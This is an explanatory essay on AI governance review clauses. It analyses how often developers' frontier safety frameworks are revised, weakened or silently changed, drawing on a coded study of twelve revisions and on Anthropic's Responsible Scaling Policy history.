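# Do scheduled review clauses make AI safety commitments track new evidence?

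## What a review clause is and how to test one

A review clause is a provision that obliges someone to re-examine a rule or commitment by a set date or at a fixed interval. Legislators have long put such clauses into laws on subjects where they expect the facts to change, and many AI statutes, technical standards and company safety policies now include them too. Meeting a review date does not guarantee that a policy reflects new evidence, because a company can meet the date by changing only the version number rather than revising the policy in light of what it has learned.

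People usually argue for review clauses on the grounds that AI capabilities are hard to predict. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that neither engineers nor policymakers can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do, and that by the time anyone understands a capability properly, it may be too late to act on it. Their example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems that the mathematician Terence Tao expected to resist AI for several years. Earlier models had solved 2% of the problems when OpenAI's o3 solved over 25%. As a remedy, they borrow an approach from environmental management, where regulators adjust rules as information comes in.

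*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) gives a plainer reason: obsolete rules survive through inertia unless something automatically prompts a review. The idea reached AI policy early. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out ways for governments to control AI through its hardware, and one of its five guardrails is that governments should periodically revisit which technologies they control.

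### Frontier safety frameworks

Many of these commitments are in frontier safety frameworks. A frontier safety framework is a developer's own published policy on how it will test its most capable models for catastrophic risk and what it will do with the results. Twelve developers published one after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, under names such as Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic), Preparedness Framework (OpenAI) and Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind). *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how these documents change, finds the same parts in each. The developer defines capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which it must have stronger safeguards. It also commits to evaluating whether a model has crossed a threshold and specifies a consequence if one has.

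A threshold can be hard to interpret, so a commitment can change in practice without any change to its text, depending on who applies it. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic will treat it as met on two conditions. Overall capabilities must be advancing, or about to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating that research, with extra computing power and other inputs ruled out as the explanation. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Days later Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, read a report by METR colleagues on Anthropic's research and concluded that the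 company had already crossed it.

These frameworks began as voluntary promises and now have some legal force. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must maintain a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish one and, within thirty days of any material change, to publish the new text with a justification.

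### Four ways to bring a rule back for review

The simplest kind of review clause sets a fixed date. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, it wrote that it expects a formal review "no later than 2028". Once a fixed date passes, the rule has no further review scheduled unless the reviewers set a new date.

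Under a recurring interval, each review is due a set time after the last. The California act uses one, requiring a large developer to review its framework "at least once per year". Article 112 of the EU AI Act mixes fixed dates with intervals of different lengths for different parts of the law.

An event trigger requires a review when a specified event happens, whatever the date. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares aviation certification with AI governance, describes an example from DO-330, the standard for qualifying software tools used to build certified aircraft systems. A tool must go through qualification again if a change to it affects the relationship between its outputs and the certification objectives, but not if the change demonstrably leaves that relationship unaffected. The applicant, not the certifier, has to prove which case applies. An AI equivalent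 might require a new assessment whenever the operator updates a system's document collection by more than a stated amount.

Under a sunset clause, a rule expires on a set date unless someone renews it. In the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, for example, Congress provided that many of the new surveillance powers "shall cease to have effect on December 31, 2005". Unlike the other designs, which leave the old rule in place if the legislature does nothing, a sunset clause ends it, so anyone who wants to keep the rule has to get it renewed. This is a hazard for a safety rule, because its opponents only have to wait for it to expire.

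Dates and triggers fail in different ways. A review date is unambiguous, but it may arrive when there is nothing to review, and a lot can happen in the months before it. A trigger follows events more closely, but only if somebody notices the event and admits that it counts. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* argues that every governance document should state the conditions under which it stops being valid, and finds that no current AI instrument does so to its standard; the default is "implicit permanent validity".

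Kolt and colleagues found something similar when they compared American, European and Chinese instruments. All had some mechanism for adapting, but none specified what kind of information should trigger it. For instance, it is unclear what the EU would have to learn before adding a use of AI to its high-risk list or removing one. They do not consider this a defect, because rules that try to foresee every contingency tend to fail, and an open-ended standard leaves regulators room to respond. That is a fair defence of discretion, but outsiders cannot show that a regulator ignored its trigger if the regulator never named one.

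### Reviewing and changing

A duty to review is much weaker than a duty to change. The California provision requires a developer to review its framework and update it "as appropriate", and the developer decides what is appropriate. A company can comply by reading its policy once a year and changing nothing. In other cases, the reviewer lacks the power to make changes. A regulator may report that a statute is out of date, but only the legislature can amend it. Even a sunset clause only forces a decision, because the legislature can renew the old text unchanged.

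For this reason, the fact that a review took place settles very little. Each case in what follows faces the same five questions:

1. Did the rule carry a date or an interval for its own review?
2. Did those responsible meet it?
3. Did any commitment change materially?
4. In which direction did it change?
5. What prompted the change: the date itself, new evidence, an incident, a model launch, a competitor's move, a new law or a political instruction?

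The third question needs a definition of material change that two readers would apply the same way. A material change is a change to a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible actor, strength of obligation, disclosure or consequence. Zhu codes company frameworks on these six dimensions and adds some rules borrowed from legal drafting. Moving from "must" to "may" weakens an obligation. Dropping an item from a list that opens with "including" is material because such a list guarantees coverage of everything it names, but dropping an item that follows "for example" is not, because it was only an illustration. Zhu counts a commitment as weakened if it grows stronger in one respect and weaker in another, a defensible convention that slightly biases any tally towards weakening.

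A substantive revision materially strengthens or weakens at least one commitment, while a cosmetic revision changes only wording, layout or names. Research on companies' internal AI governance gives some reason to expect cosmetic revisions. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a survey of five years of empirical studies, warns of "symbolic compliance", in which an organisation adopts review processes that satisfy a regulator without changing what it does. The survey calls the pattern well documented in other fields and suggests that it may already be emerging in AI.

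Raposo (2026) uses "cosmetic" more loosely in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. Raposo calls the EU's 2026 amendments to its AI Act "more cosmetic than real", arguing that they mostly allowed more time and left the law's real faults unfixed. By the definition here, a postponement is material even if the legislature changed only a few words, because a company whose duty is moved from this year to a later date has a weaker obligation in the meantime.

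Most readers rely on the publisher's own account of a revision to find out what changed. This account may be a changelog, an announcement or a redline (a marked-up copy showing every textual difference), but some publishers provide none. Zhu's silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify, and it measures how far readers can trust the account.

The fifth question is the hardest, because it concerns motives. Publishers usually give a reason for a revision, but they have an interest in giving a good one. Timing is a partial check. If a company revises its framework in the week it launches a model, half a year before the review is due, the review date is very unlikely to be the cause. Often both the date and the evidence contribute, because people revise when the review is due and use the evidence to decide what to write. The clause then deserves some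 credit, but only if the revision would otherwise have come later or not at all, which the public record seldom shows.

### When a change follows the evidence

An evidence-tracking revision is a substantive revision made because of new evidence about capabilities, risks or safeguards, and in the direction that evidence supports. Many substantive revisions don't meet this definition. For example, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI imposed reporting requirements on developers and set dozens of tasks for federal agencies, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. On the five questions, the order as a whole had no review date to meet, and the revocation was a material change that weakened obligations. It happened because of a change of president, not because of any new finding about what AI models could do.

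Whether a revision tightens or weakens a commitment does not show whether it tracked the evidence. Tests may show that a company set a threshold too low, or that an expensive safeguard stops nothing, and then a weaker commitment is the right response. A company that tightens its policy because a rival has just done so may make its models safer, but it is responding to the rival rather than to evidence. The evidence need not be conclusive. Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators may need to amend safety standards on interim results from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model), because where harms spread quickly, the damage from waiting for the final report can multiply.

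A review that changes nothing may also be a good one. If reviewers examine a year of new test results and find that a threshold is still in the right place, they should leave it alone, which also spares everyone who has to comply from adjusting to a new text. But outsiders cannot tell such a review from one that nobody seriously carried out unless the reviewers publish what they examined and why they were satisfied.

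### The arithmetic of delay

Even when reviewers are perfectly conscientious, the rule they write relies on old evidence. Let T be the number of months between reviews, and let L be the drafting lag, the number of months between when reviewers stop taking in evidence and when the new text takes effect. The evidence behind the rule is L months old when the rule takes effect and L + T months old when the next revision replaces it. Its age rises steadily in between, so the average is L + T/2 months.

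Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every d months. The measure grows by a factor of 2^((L+T)/d) between the close of evidence and the rule's replacement.

The best-known published figure for d comes from METR, which estimates models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. METR (2026) gave a doubling time of around seven months for the best models from 2019 to 2025. The table uses that figure and two illustrative ones, six months and four months.

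| Months between reviews (T) | Drafting lag (L) | Average age of evidence | Greatest age | Growth if d = 7 | Growth if d = 6 | Growth if d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 9 months | 15 months | 4.4× | 5.7× | 13× |
| 24 | 6 | 18 months | 30 months | 20× | 32× | 181× |
| 48 | 12 | 36 months | 60 months | 380× | 1,024× | 32,768× |

The first row is roughly what a company with an annual review might manage, and the last is roughly what a legislature with a four-year cycle might. The growth factor increases exponentially with the delay, so when d is six months, a delay four times as long raises the factor from about 6 to about 1,000.

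Cutting a month from L lowers the average age of the evidence by a month, twice as much as cutting a month from T. Even with frequent reviews, slow drafting can therefore leave a rule resting on old evidence. If a yearly review feeds a two-year rulemaking, the evidence behind the rule is 30 months old on average. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that American agencies are slow because they must set criteria that a court will not find arbitrary or capricious, and must ordinarily send significant rules to a White House office for review. A company faces neither requirement and can revise its framework in weeks if it chooses.

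The parts of a document need not share one review interval T. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) proposes a formula that gives unstable or legally uncertain rules shorter intervals than settled ones. In its worked example, stable guidance comes up for review about every 570 days, but the inputs are invented, so the number is not evidence for any particular interval. The principle is still sound, though few AI instruments follow it.

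With T = 12, L = 3 and d = 6, skipping one review raises the growth factor from 5.7 to about 23. A genuine review lowers the factor even if it leaves the text unchanged, because the rule then rests on more recent evidence.

An event trigger replaces T in the sum with the time needed to detect the event, which may be short but is never zero. According to METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR also skips some models because it lacks the capacity to evaluate them. In May 2026 it added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in another METR assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.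 A trigger that depends on such a measurement therefore becomes less reliable at the point when it starts to matter.

The growth factors are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. This is reassuring about the trend, but small errors in the doubling time compound over long periods. If d is within 10% of six months, the 5.7 in the first row could be anything from 4.8 to 6.9, and the 1,024 in the last could be anything from about 550 to 2,200.

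The same multiple in time horizon can also reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a tenfold rise. The tasks are also tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's trend with data released by OpenAI and Google on AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than the companies' own figures, and OpenAI's internal horizon had grown far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend implied. If Naam is right, d is longer for ordinary research work than for benchmark tasks, and every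 factor in the table shrinks.

This arithmetic does not show that an old rule is wrong. How badly a rule ages depends on what it is tied to. A control that applies above a fixed amount of computing power becomes less effective as algorithms improve and developers get the same ability from less hardware. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this as one of the limits of their own proposals. Anthropic's acceleration threshold is defined as a multiple of an earlier pace of progress, so it should stay meaningful for longer. A duty to report serious incidents to a regulator within a set number of days hardly depends on the level of capability.

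## How much changes when a company revises its safety framework

A developer can rewrite its own framework whenever it likes, and Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Finding out what changed means comparing two long documents line by line, and few outsiders have done it. The main exception is *Silent Revision*, in which Zhu compared successive versions commitment by commitment.

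Zhu collected 43 framework versions from the twelve developers. Five (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA) had not issued a second numbered version by September 2026, roughly 18 months or more after their first. The other seven had issued nineteen revisions in total.

### How the study worked

Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve of those nineteen revisions. A commitment here is any statement that binds the developer to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". A plain description of what the company does counts as a full-strength commitment because policies usually state standing practices that way.

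Zhu classified each commitment in the older version as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. A relocated commitment survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. Zhu then searched the newer version for added commitments. Everything except retention is a material change on at least one of Zhu's six dimensions. For example, xAI changed the responsible actor when it stopped promising that outsiders would test its safeguards.

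Each change was then classified as announced, partly announced or silent, based on the developer's own account of the revision. A change was announced if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta's changelog, for instance, states that the measure for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". A change was partly announced if the account named the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but not what happened to it. For example, Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to every twelve, but its changelog mentions only "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A change was silent if the account did not point to it, as when OpenAI dropped a commitment to enable external research and government access.

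The silent revision rate comes in two forms, depending on how one treats the partly announced changes:

- Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI's revision of its Preparedness Framework made 42 material changes. A reader of the changelog could identify 18 of them, would know roughly where to look for another 14 but not what to expect, and would learn nothing of the other 10. The share of changes left undisclosed is therefore 24/42 = 0.57 if the 14 partly indicated changes are counted (the strict rate) and 10/42 = 0.24 if they are not (the lenient rate).

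### What the companies changed

The table shows the twelve traced revisions. An itemised account lists individual changes, while a narrative account describes the revision in prose. The "weaker" column combines commitments that the developer weakened, removed or relocated.

| Revision | Account | Earlier commitments | Material changes | Weaker | Stronger | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
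| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 73 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 69 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Itemised | 41 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 33 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 39 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 49 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
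| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | Itemised | 40 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 17 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| xAI, 10 to 20 February 2025 | None | 42 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | None | 42 | 34 | 17 | 10 | 7 | – | – |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | None | 43 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | – | – |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | None | 48 | 44 | 24 | 10 | 10 | – | – |

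Every one of these revisions made a substantive change. Even xAI's second draft, which appeared ten days after its first, weakened one commitment. Of the 536 commitments in the older versions, 306 (57%) were changed or removed. (The table's rows add up to 307, one more than Zhu's total, but the difference doesn't affect the percentages.) Anthropic's version 3.0 left only nine of 69 commitments unchanged.

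However, the sample leans towards big revisions. Zhu left five of Anthropic's smaller updates out of the table because Anthropic had published redlines for them, which already show every edit. The one redlined update that Zhu did trace, from version 3.0 to 3.1, was still substantive but far smaller than the other revisions Zhu traced. It weakened four existing commitments, added one and left 56 unchanged.

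Most of the changes to existing commitments made them weaker. Of the 306 changes, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The share stays between 67% and 78% if any one company is left out. Leaving out the 54 changes that strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another, all of which Zhu counts as weakened, lowers the share only to 70%.

The three-quarters figure for weakening changes excludes 173 additions, because a new commitment has no earlier version to compare it with. If every addition counts as a strengthening, the twelve revisions made 250 strengthening changes and 230 weakening ones. Meta's revision accounts for 57 of the additions. The count for Naver is probably too high, since its 2024 framework is public in English only as a summary page, and some commitments that look new may have been in the full text.

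Counting added and lost promises does not show whether a framework became stronger or weaker overall, because a new promise to publish a summary counts as much as a lost promise to stop training a dangerous model. In the summer of 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the panel called this "moving the goalposts". The reviewers used a different method but judged many of the same documents, so their conclusion is not fully independent of the count.

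### What a reader of the company's account would learn

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of what had changed, and those eight contained 392 material changes. A reader could have identified 140 of them from the accounts. Another 134 were partly announced, and 118 were unannounced. The strict rate, which counts both partly announced and unannounced changes, is therefore 64%. The lenient rate, which counts only unannounced changes, is 30%.

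These averages leave out xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions. Counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the rates to 71% and 43%. Including Anthropic's redlined updates would lower the rates, but if the one Zhu traced is typical, they contain too few changes to lower them by much.

A longer explanation does not necessarily identify a larger share of the changes. On the strict reading, Anthropic's account of version 3.0 leaves 67% of the changes unidentified in more than 14,000 words, while Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1, a list of 358 words, leaves 48% unidentified. Zhu concludes that listing more separate items helps. The share of changes left unidentified on the strict reading has a rank correlation of −0.58 with the number of items and −0.24 with the number of words.

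The correlation of −0.58 is weak support because it could easily arise by chance with only eight revisions, and it shrinks to −0.13 if one uses the number of items per material change instead. There is also no clear difference between itemised and narrative accounts. The strict rate is 61% for itemised accounts and 70% for narrative ones, but when Zhu reassigned these labels among the eight revisions in every possible way, 13% of the arrangements gave a gap at least as large.

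Anthropic's redline for version 3.1 marks all five material changes, while the accompanying changelog and version-history entry fail to identify two of them. This is almost true by definition, because a redline marks every edit. But the redline does not distinguish material changes from other edits. Six of the fifteen marked passages were editorial, and for two of the five material changes, Anthropic published nothing that stated which way the commitment had changed.

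### Why weakened commitments might get less attention

On the strict reading, 130 of 187 weakened commitments (70%) went unidentified, compared with 28 of 54 strengthened ones (52%). Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations.

Structural secrecy is Diane Vaughan's term, from her study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. It means that in an organisation with many specialists, nobody sees the total effect of all the small departures from the rules. In the case of safety frameworks, the people who write the changelog would describe the themes they had in mind and overlook some of the individual commitments that changed under each theme. This fits the finding that a third of the changes were only partly announced. It doesn't explain why weakened commitments would be announced less fully than strengthened ones.

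Zhu takes the idea of decoupling from John Meyer and Brian Rowan and from Nils Brunsson. An organisation that decouples keeps the formal structure it shows to outsiders separate from what it does. It would advertise the safeguards it adds and say less about those it loosens, as the figures of 70% and 52% suggest. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, and points out that the people who write a changelog may simply be keen on the new instruments they have designed.

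The evidence for decoupling is weaker than the headline figures suggest, and structural secrecy is better supported. On the lenient reading, developers left out 33% of weakened commitments and 30% of strengthened ones, so they were vaguer about weakened commitments but not much more likely to omit them. Much of the gap on the strict reading comes from Google DeepMind, which clearly announced none of its 23 weakened commitments but 11 of its 17 strengthened ones. The strict figures for the other companies are 65% and 59%. Zhu reports that the pattern holds within seven of the eight revisions, but five of the eight contain seven or fewer strengthened commitments, so a single change can shift the comparison substantially.

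### Reliability of the coding

Language models did much of the coding. A Claude model assisted with the first pass, Zhu decided the doubtful cases, and other runs and versions of Claude did the reliability checks. No human coded the changes independently of Zhu, who also wrote the codebook and had a hypothesis to test. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies studied. There is no obvious sign that using Claude favored Anthropic, since 93% of the changes to existing commitments in version 3.0 of its framework were coded as weaker, one of the highest shares in the table.

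The checks measure agreement between coders with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two further Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. Their agreement with the final codes was 0.92 or higher on what had happened to each commitment, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the developer had announced the change, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

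That boundary has a small effect on the strict rate, which on the sample was 52% and 55% under the two models' codes and 58% under the final codes. The lenient rate is less stable. When Zhu re-examined 249 disputed cases and moved many from silent to partly announced, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. It would therefore be unwise to rely on the 30% figure. The finding that developers mostly weakened existing commitments held throughout.

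The rates also depend on how finely the document is divided. If a changelog mentions a theme without details, splitting one commitment under that theme into three turns one unidentified change into three. Zhu recalculated the rates by section, counting a whole section as announced if the account identified any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The 64% figure is more useful to someone who relies on a single commitment, while the section figure is better for someone who wants a general sense of what changed.

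Zhu also has no equivalent figure for any other regulated field, so it is unclear whether leaving two-thirds of changes unidentified is unusually bad or ordinary for documents of this kind.

### Weakening and evidence

The study measures whether revisions are substantive and whether readers can see what changed, but not whether the revisions follow evidence. Zhu recorded what happened to each commitment but not what the company had learned in the meantime, so the 75% may include commitments that the company was right to weaken.

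One of Anthropic's changes shows how hard it is to judge whether a revision weakens a framework. Its old policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Version 3.0 replaced this with a risk report every three to six months. Under the codebook, the loss of the computing-power trigger counts as a weakening, which is reasonable because a model might improve a great deal between reports. But a fixed interval is easier to check than an estimate of effective computing power, and a company that had found the estimate unreliable might reasonably have made the same change.

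Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. During the work, xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks, and both replaced some firm or specific commitments with vaguer or discretionary ones without a clear justification. Google DeepMind's earlier framework, for instance, named three internal councils with oversight of it, while the revised version refers instead to an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues accept that the companies may have learned that the original commitments were badly calibrated, or may have changed the public document but not their internal practice. They object that, without stated reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether either explanation is true or the companies simply weakened their commitments.

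Their tables list only changes that lowered a score, so they make the revisions look worse than a full count would. Zhu's figures for the same two revisions show 34 weaker commitments, 17 stronger ones and 15 additions. A company would probably produce a mixture like this whether it was responding to evidence or trying to distract attention from its weaker commitments.

Stelling and colleagues give Anthropic's version 3.0 as the counterexample. It removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally, and Anthropic explained at length why it thought this was right. Yet 58 of the revision's 86 material changes are unidentified on the strict reading, and 27 are silent even on the lenient one. A company can therefore argue fully and honestly for its main decision while leaving readers unaware of dozens of other changes.

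### Edits that nobody announces

Some changes never appear in a changelog because the company does not present them as revisions. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without a new version label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname, but in one file Meta narrowed its framework's scope from models that match or exceed the frontier to only those that exceed it.

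The Midas Project, a nonprofit, watches for edits like this and publishes them in its AI Policy Watchtower log. In March 2025 it noticed that Anthropic had deleted from its website a set of voluntary commitments made under the Biden administration in 2023. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported a reply from Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, that the company still intended to honour them. Anthropic was still reporting on its voluntary commitments in July 2026, in an overview arranged by theme, so the deletion did not mean that it had given them up.

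A log of cases can show that unannounced edits happen, but not how common they are, and the Watchtower has no published test of whether two people would log the same edits. It does cover breaches and narrow interpretations of rules, which a comparison of texts would miss. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sorts the Midas Project's recent cases into companies that rewrote a rule, companies that interpreted a rule so narrowly that it did not apply, and companies that ignored one. Only the rewrites would show up in Zhu's figures, so a company that releases a model in breach of its own threshold, but leaves the threshold unchanged, has a silent revision rate of zero.

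### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes requiring a developer that revises its framework to list each material change to a commitment, and the direction of that change, in a form that readers can check against the text. California already requires a justification for material changes, and the EU code requires a changelog, but a developer can satisfy either requirement with a general statement about a group of commitments. Such statements account for the one-third of changes that were only partly announced.

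So far, there is no sign that a duty to justify changes makes them easier to see. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions with an account that came before that date and 67% in the five that came after. With xAI's revisions included, the share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them fell from 78% to 72%. These figures cannot show that the law failed, because the two groups contain different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

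Auditors would gain the most from a list of changes. They compare what a company does with what it has promised, and an auditor who reads only the current text accepts every unannounced change as the new baseline. Researchers have the same problem. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* names the policy version for several developers, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced with 3.0 and then updated four times. Naming the version, as Zhu recommends, at least lets readers know to check for later changes.

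The main objection is that a company could meet the duty in form alone. Zhu raises this and gives the example of a redline that marks every edit but leaves readers to work out which ones matter. A list of material changes may omit an awkward one, because the developer decides what counts as material and California's law does not define the term. Requiring both documents would address much of this, because readers could check the redline for changes that the list omits. The EU's AI Office, which already receives signatories' updates, could do the same and calculate the silent revision rate itself.

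A complete list of changes would let outsiders ask for the evidence behind each one. At present, they often do not know that a commitment has changed. The list would still not show that the company had good reasons for the changes.

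## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. Every revision has a changelog entry, and most entries include a reason, so outsiders can compare the company's explanation for a change with what was happening at the time.

The early versions of the policy relied on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are numbered sets of safeguards. A model that reached a capability threshold needed the safeguards of the next level up. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 removed that commitment.

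The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the company's policy page give this history:

| Version | In force from | Days since last version | Main changes | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | First version | – |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | New thresholds, a longer evaluation interval, less detailed rules on testing and safeguards | A year's experience had shown a need for flexibility |
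| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | A new weapons threshold; AI research threshold split in two; no more duty to define the next level's evaluations in advance | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | More insiders excluded from the ASL-3 security standard | The main threats do not depend on insiders stealing a model |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Complete rewrite; no unilateral pause; risk reports and a roadmap added | One company cannot control the overall risk |
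| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | AI research threshold reworded; freedom to pause stated | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | New powers over external review for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company | None given |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Threshold for novel weapons redefined; rules on off-cycle updates refined | A closer match to the threat |
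| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | AI research threshold narrowed; risk reports may describe the company as it was up to 30 days earlier | Problems raised in discussion; more thorough reports |

Anthropic has no deadline for revising the policy, so none of these gaps made a revision early or late. According to GovAI, the first version and its successors promise regular updates, but "regular" does not specify an interval. Under version 3.4, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, proposes changes "as needed". Anthropic deals with legal duties such as California's annual review in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

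Model launches explain some of the timing. Version 2.0 came out a week before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and version 2.2 came out eight days before Claude Opus 4. The five versions from 3.0 to 3.4 then appeared within 134 days, as Anthropic adjusted its rewrite of the policy. Anthropic launched new flagship models on 1 September 2026 and again on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026) without revising the policy, and version 3.4 was still current when the company updated its policy page on 2 December.

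### The evaluation that was three days late

Version 1.0 set no date for reviewing the policy, but it required Anthropic to evaluate its models for dangerous capabilities every three months. In 2024 Anthropic finished one round three days late, which it disclosed on its policy page when it published version 2.0. It said the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation, the techniques for getting a model to show the most it can do. The new version extended the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". In the changelog, Anthropic adds that the three-month interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones.

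Another admission from the same review supports this explanation. Some of the evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A hurried team is more likely to omit such techniques, and omitting them can make an evaluation underestimate a model.

The extension was still out of proportion to the problem. A three-day overrun suggests that three months was slightly too short for that round, but Anthropic doubled the interval to six months. If capabilities double every six months, they grow by 41% between quarterly evaluations and by 100% between half-yearly ones. The separate trigger based on effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) partly made up for the longer interval. But the time limit was meant to catch improvements made after a model's main training, which can be large without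 much extra computing power.

Someone sceptical of self-written rules would also look at how Anthropic dealt with the other shortfalls it found. It reported four:

- It had finished the evaluations three days late.
- It had replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy, which on one reading it had to do.
- It had left out some elicitation techniques.
- It had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the required sixfold margin for further scaling.

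Anthropic judged that all four cases posed minimal risk. It rewrote the policy to deal with three of them and relied on changing its practice only for the missing techniques. It drew two lessons, that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track its compliance better.

The new six-month interval was a substantive change that weakened a commitment. Anthropic's experience of running the tests is evidence about how well a safeguard works, so the change arguably tracked evidence, but that evidence supported a longer interval without supporting six months in particular. Other changes in version 2.0 have a similar basis. Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards because it had come to believe that the level of ability it first chose did not require them. It dropped the sixfold margin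 because the science of evaluation could not yet support such precise predictions. Both are plausible lessons from a first year, though the changelog gives Anthropic's conclusions without the data.

### A narrower security standard, eight days before a launch

The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Until May 2025, the only insiders it did not require protection against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee working for a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 of the policy changed a footnote to extend this exception to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3 safeguards.

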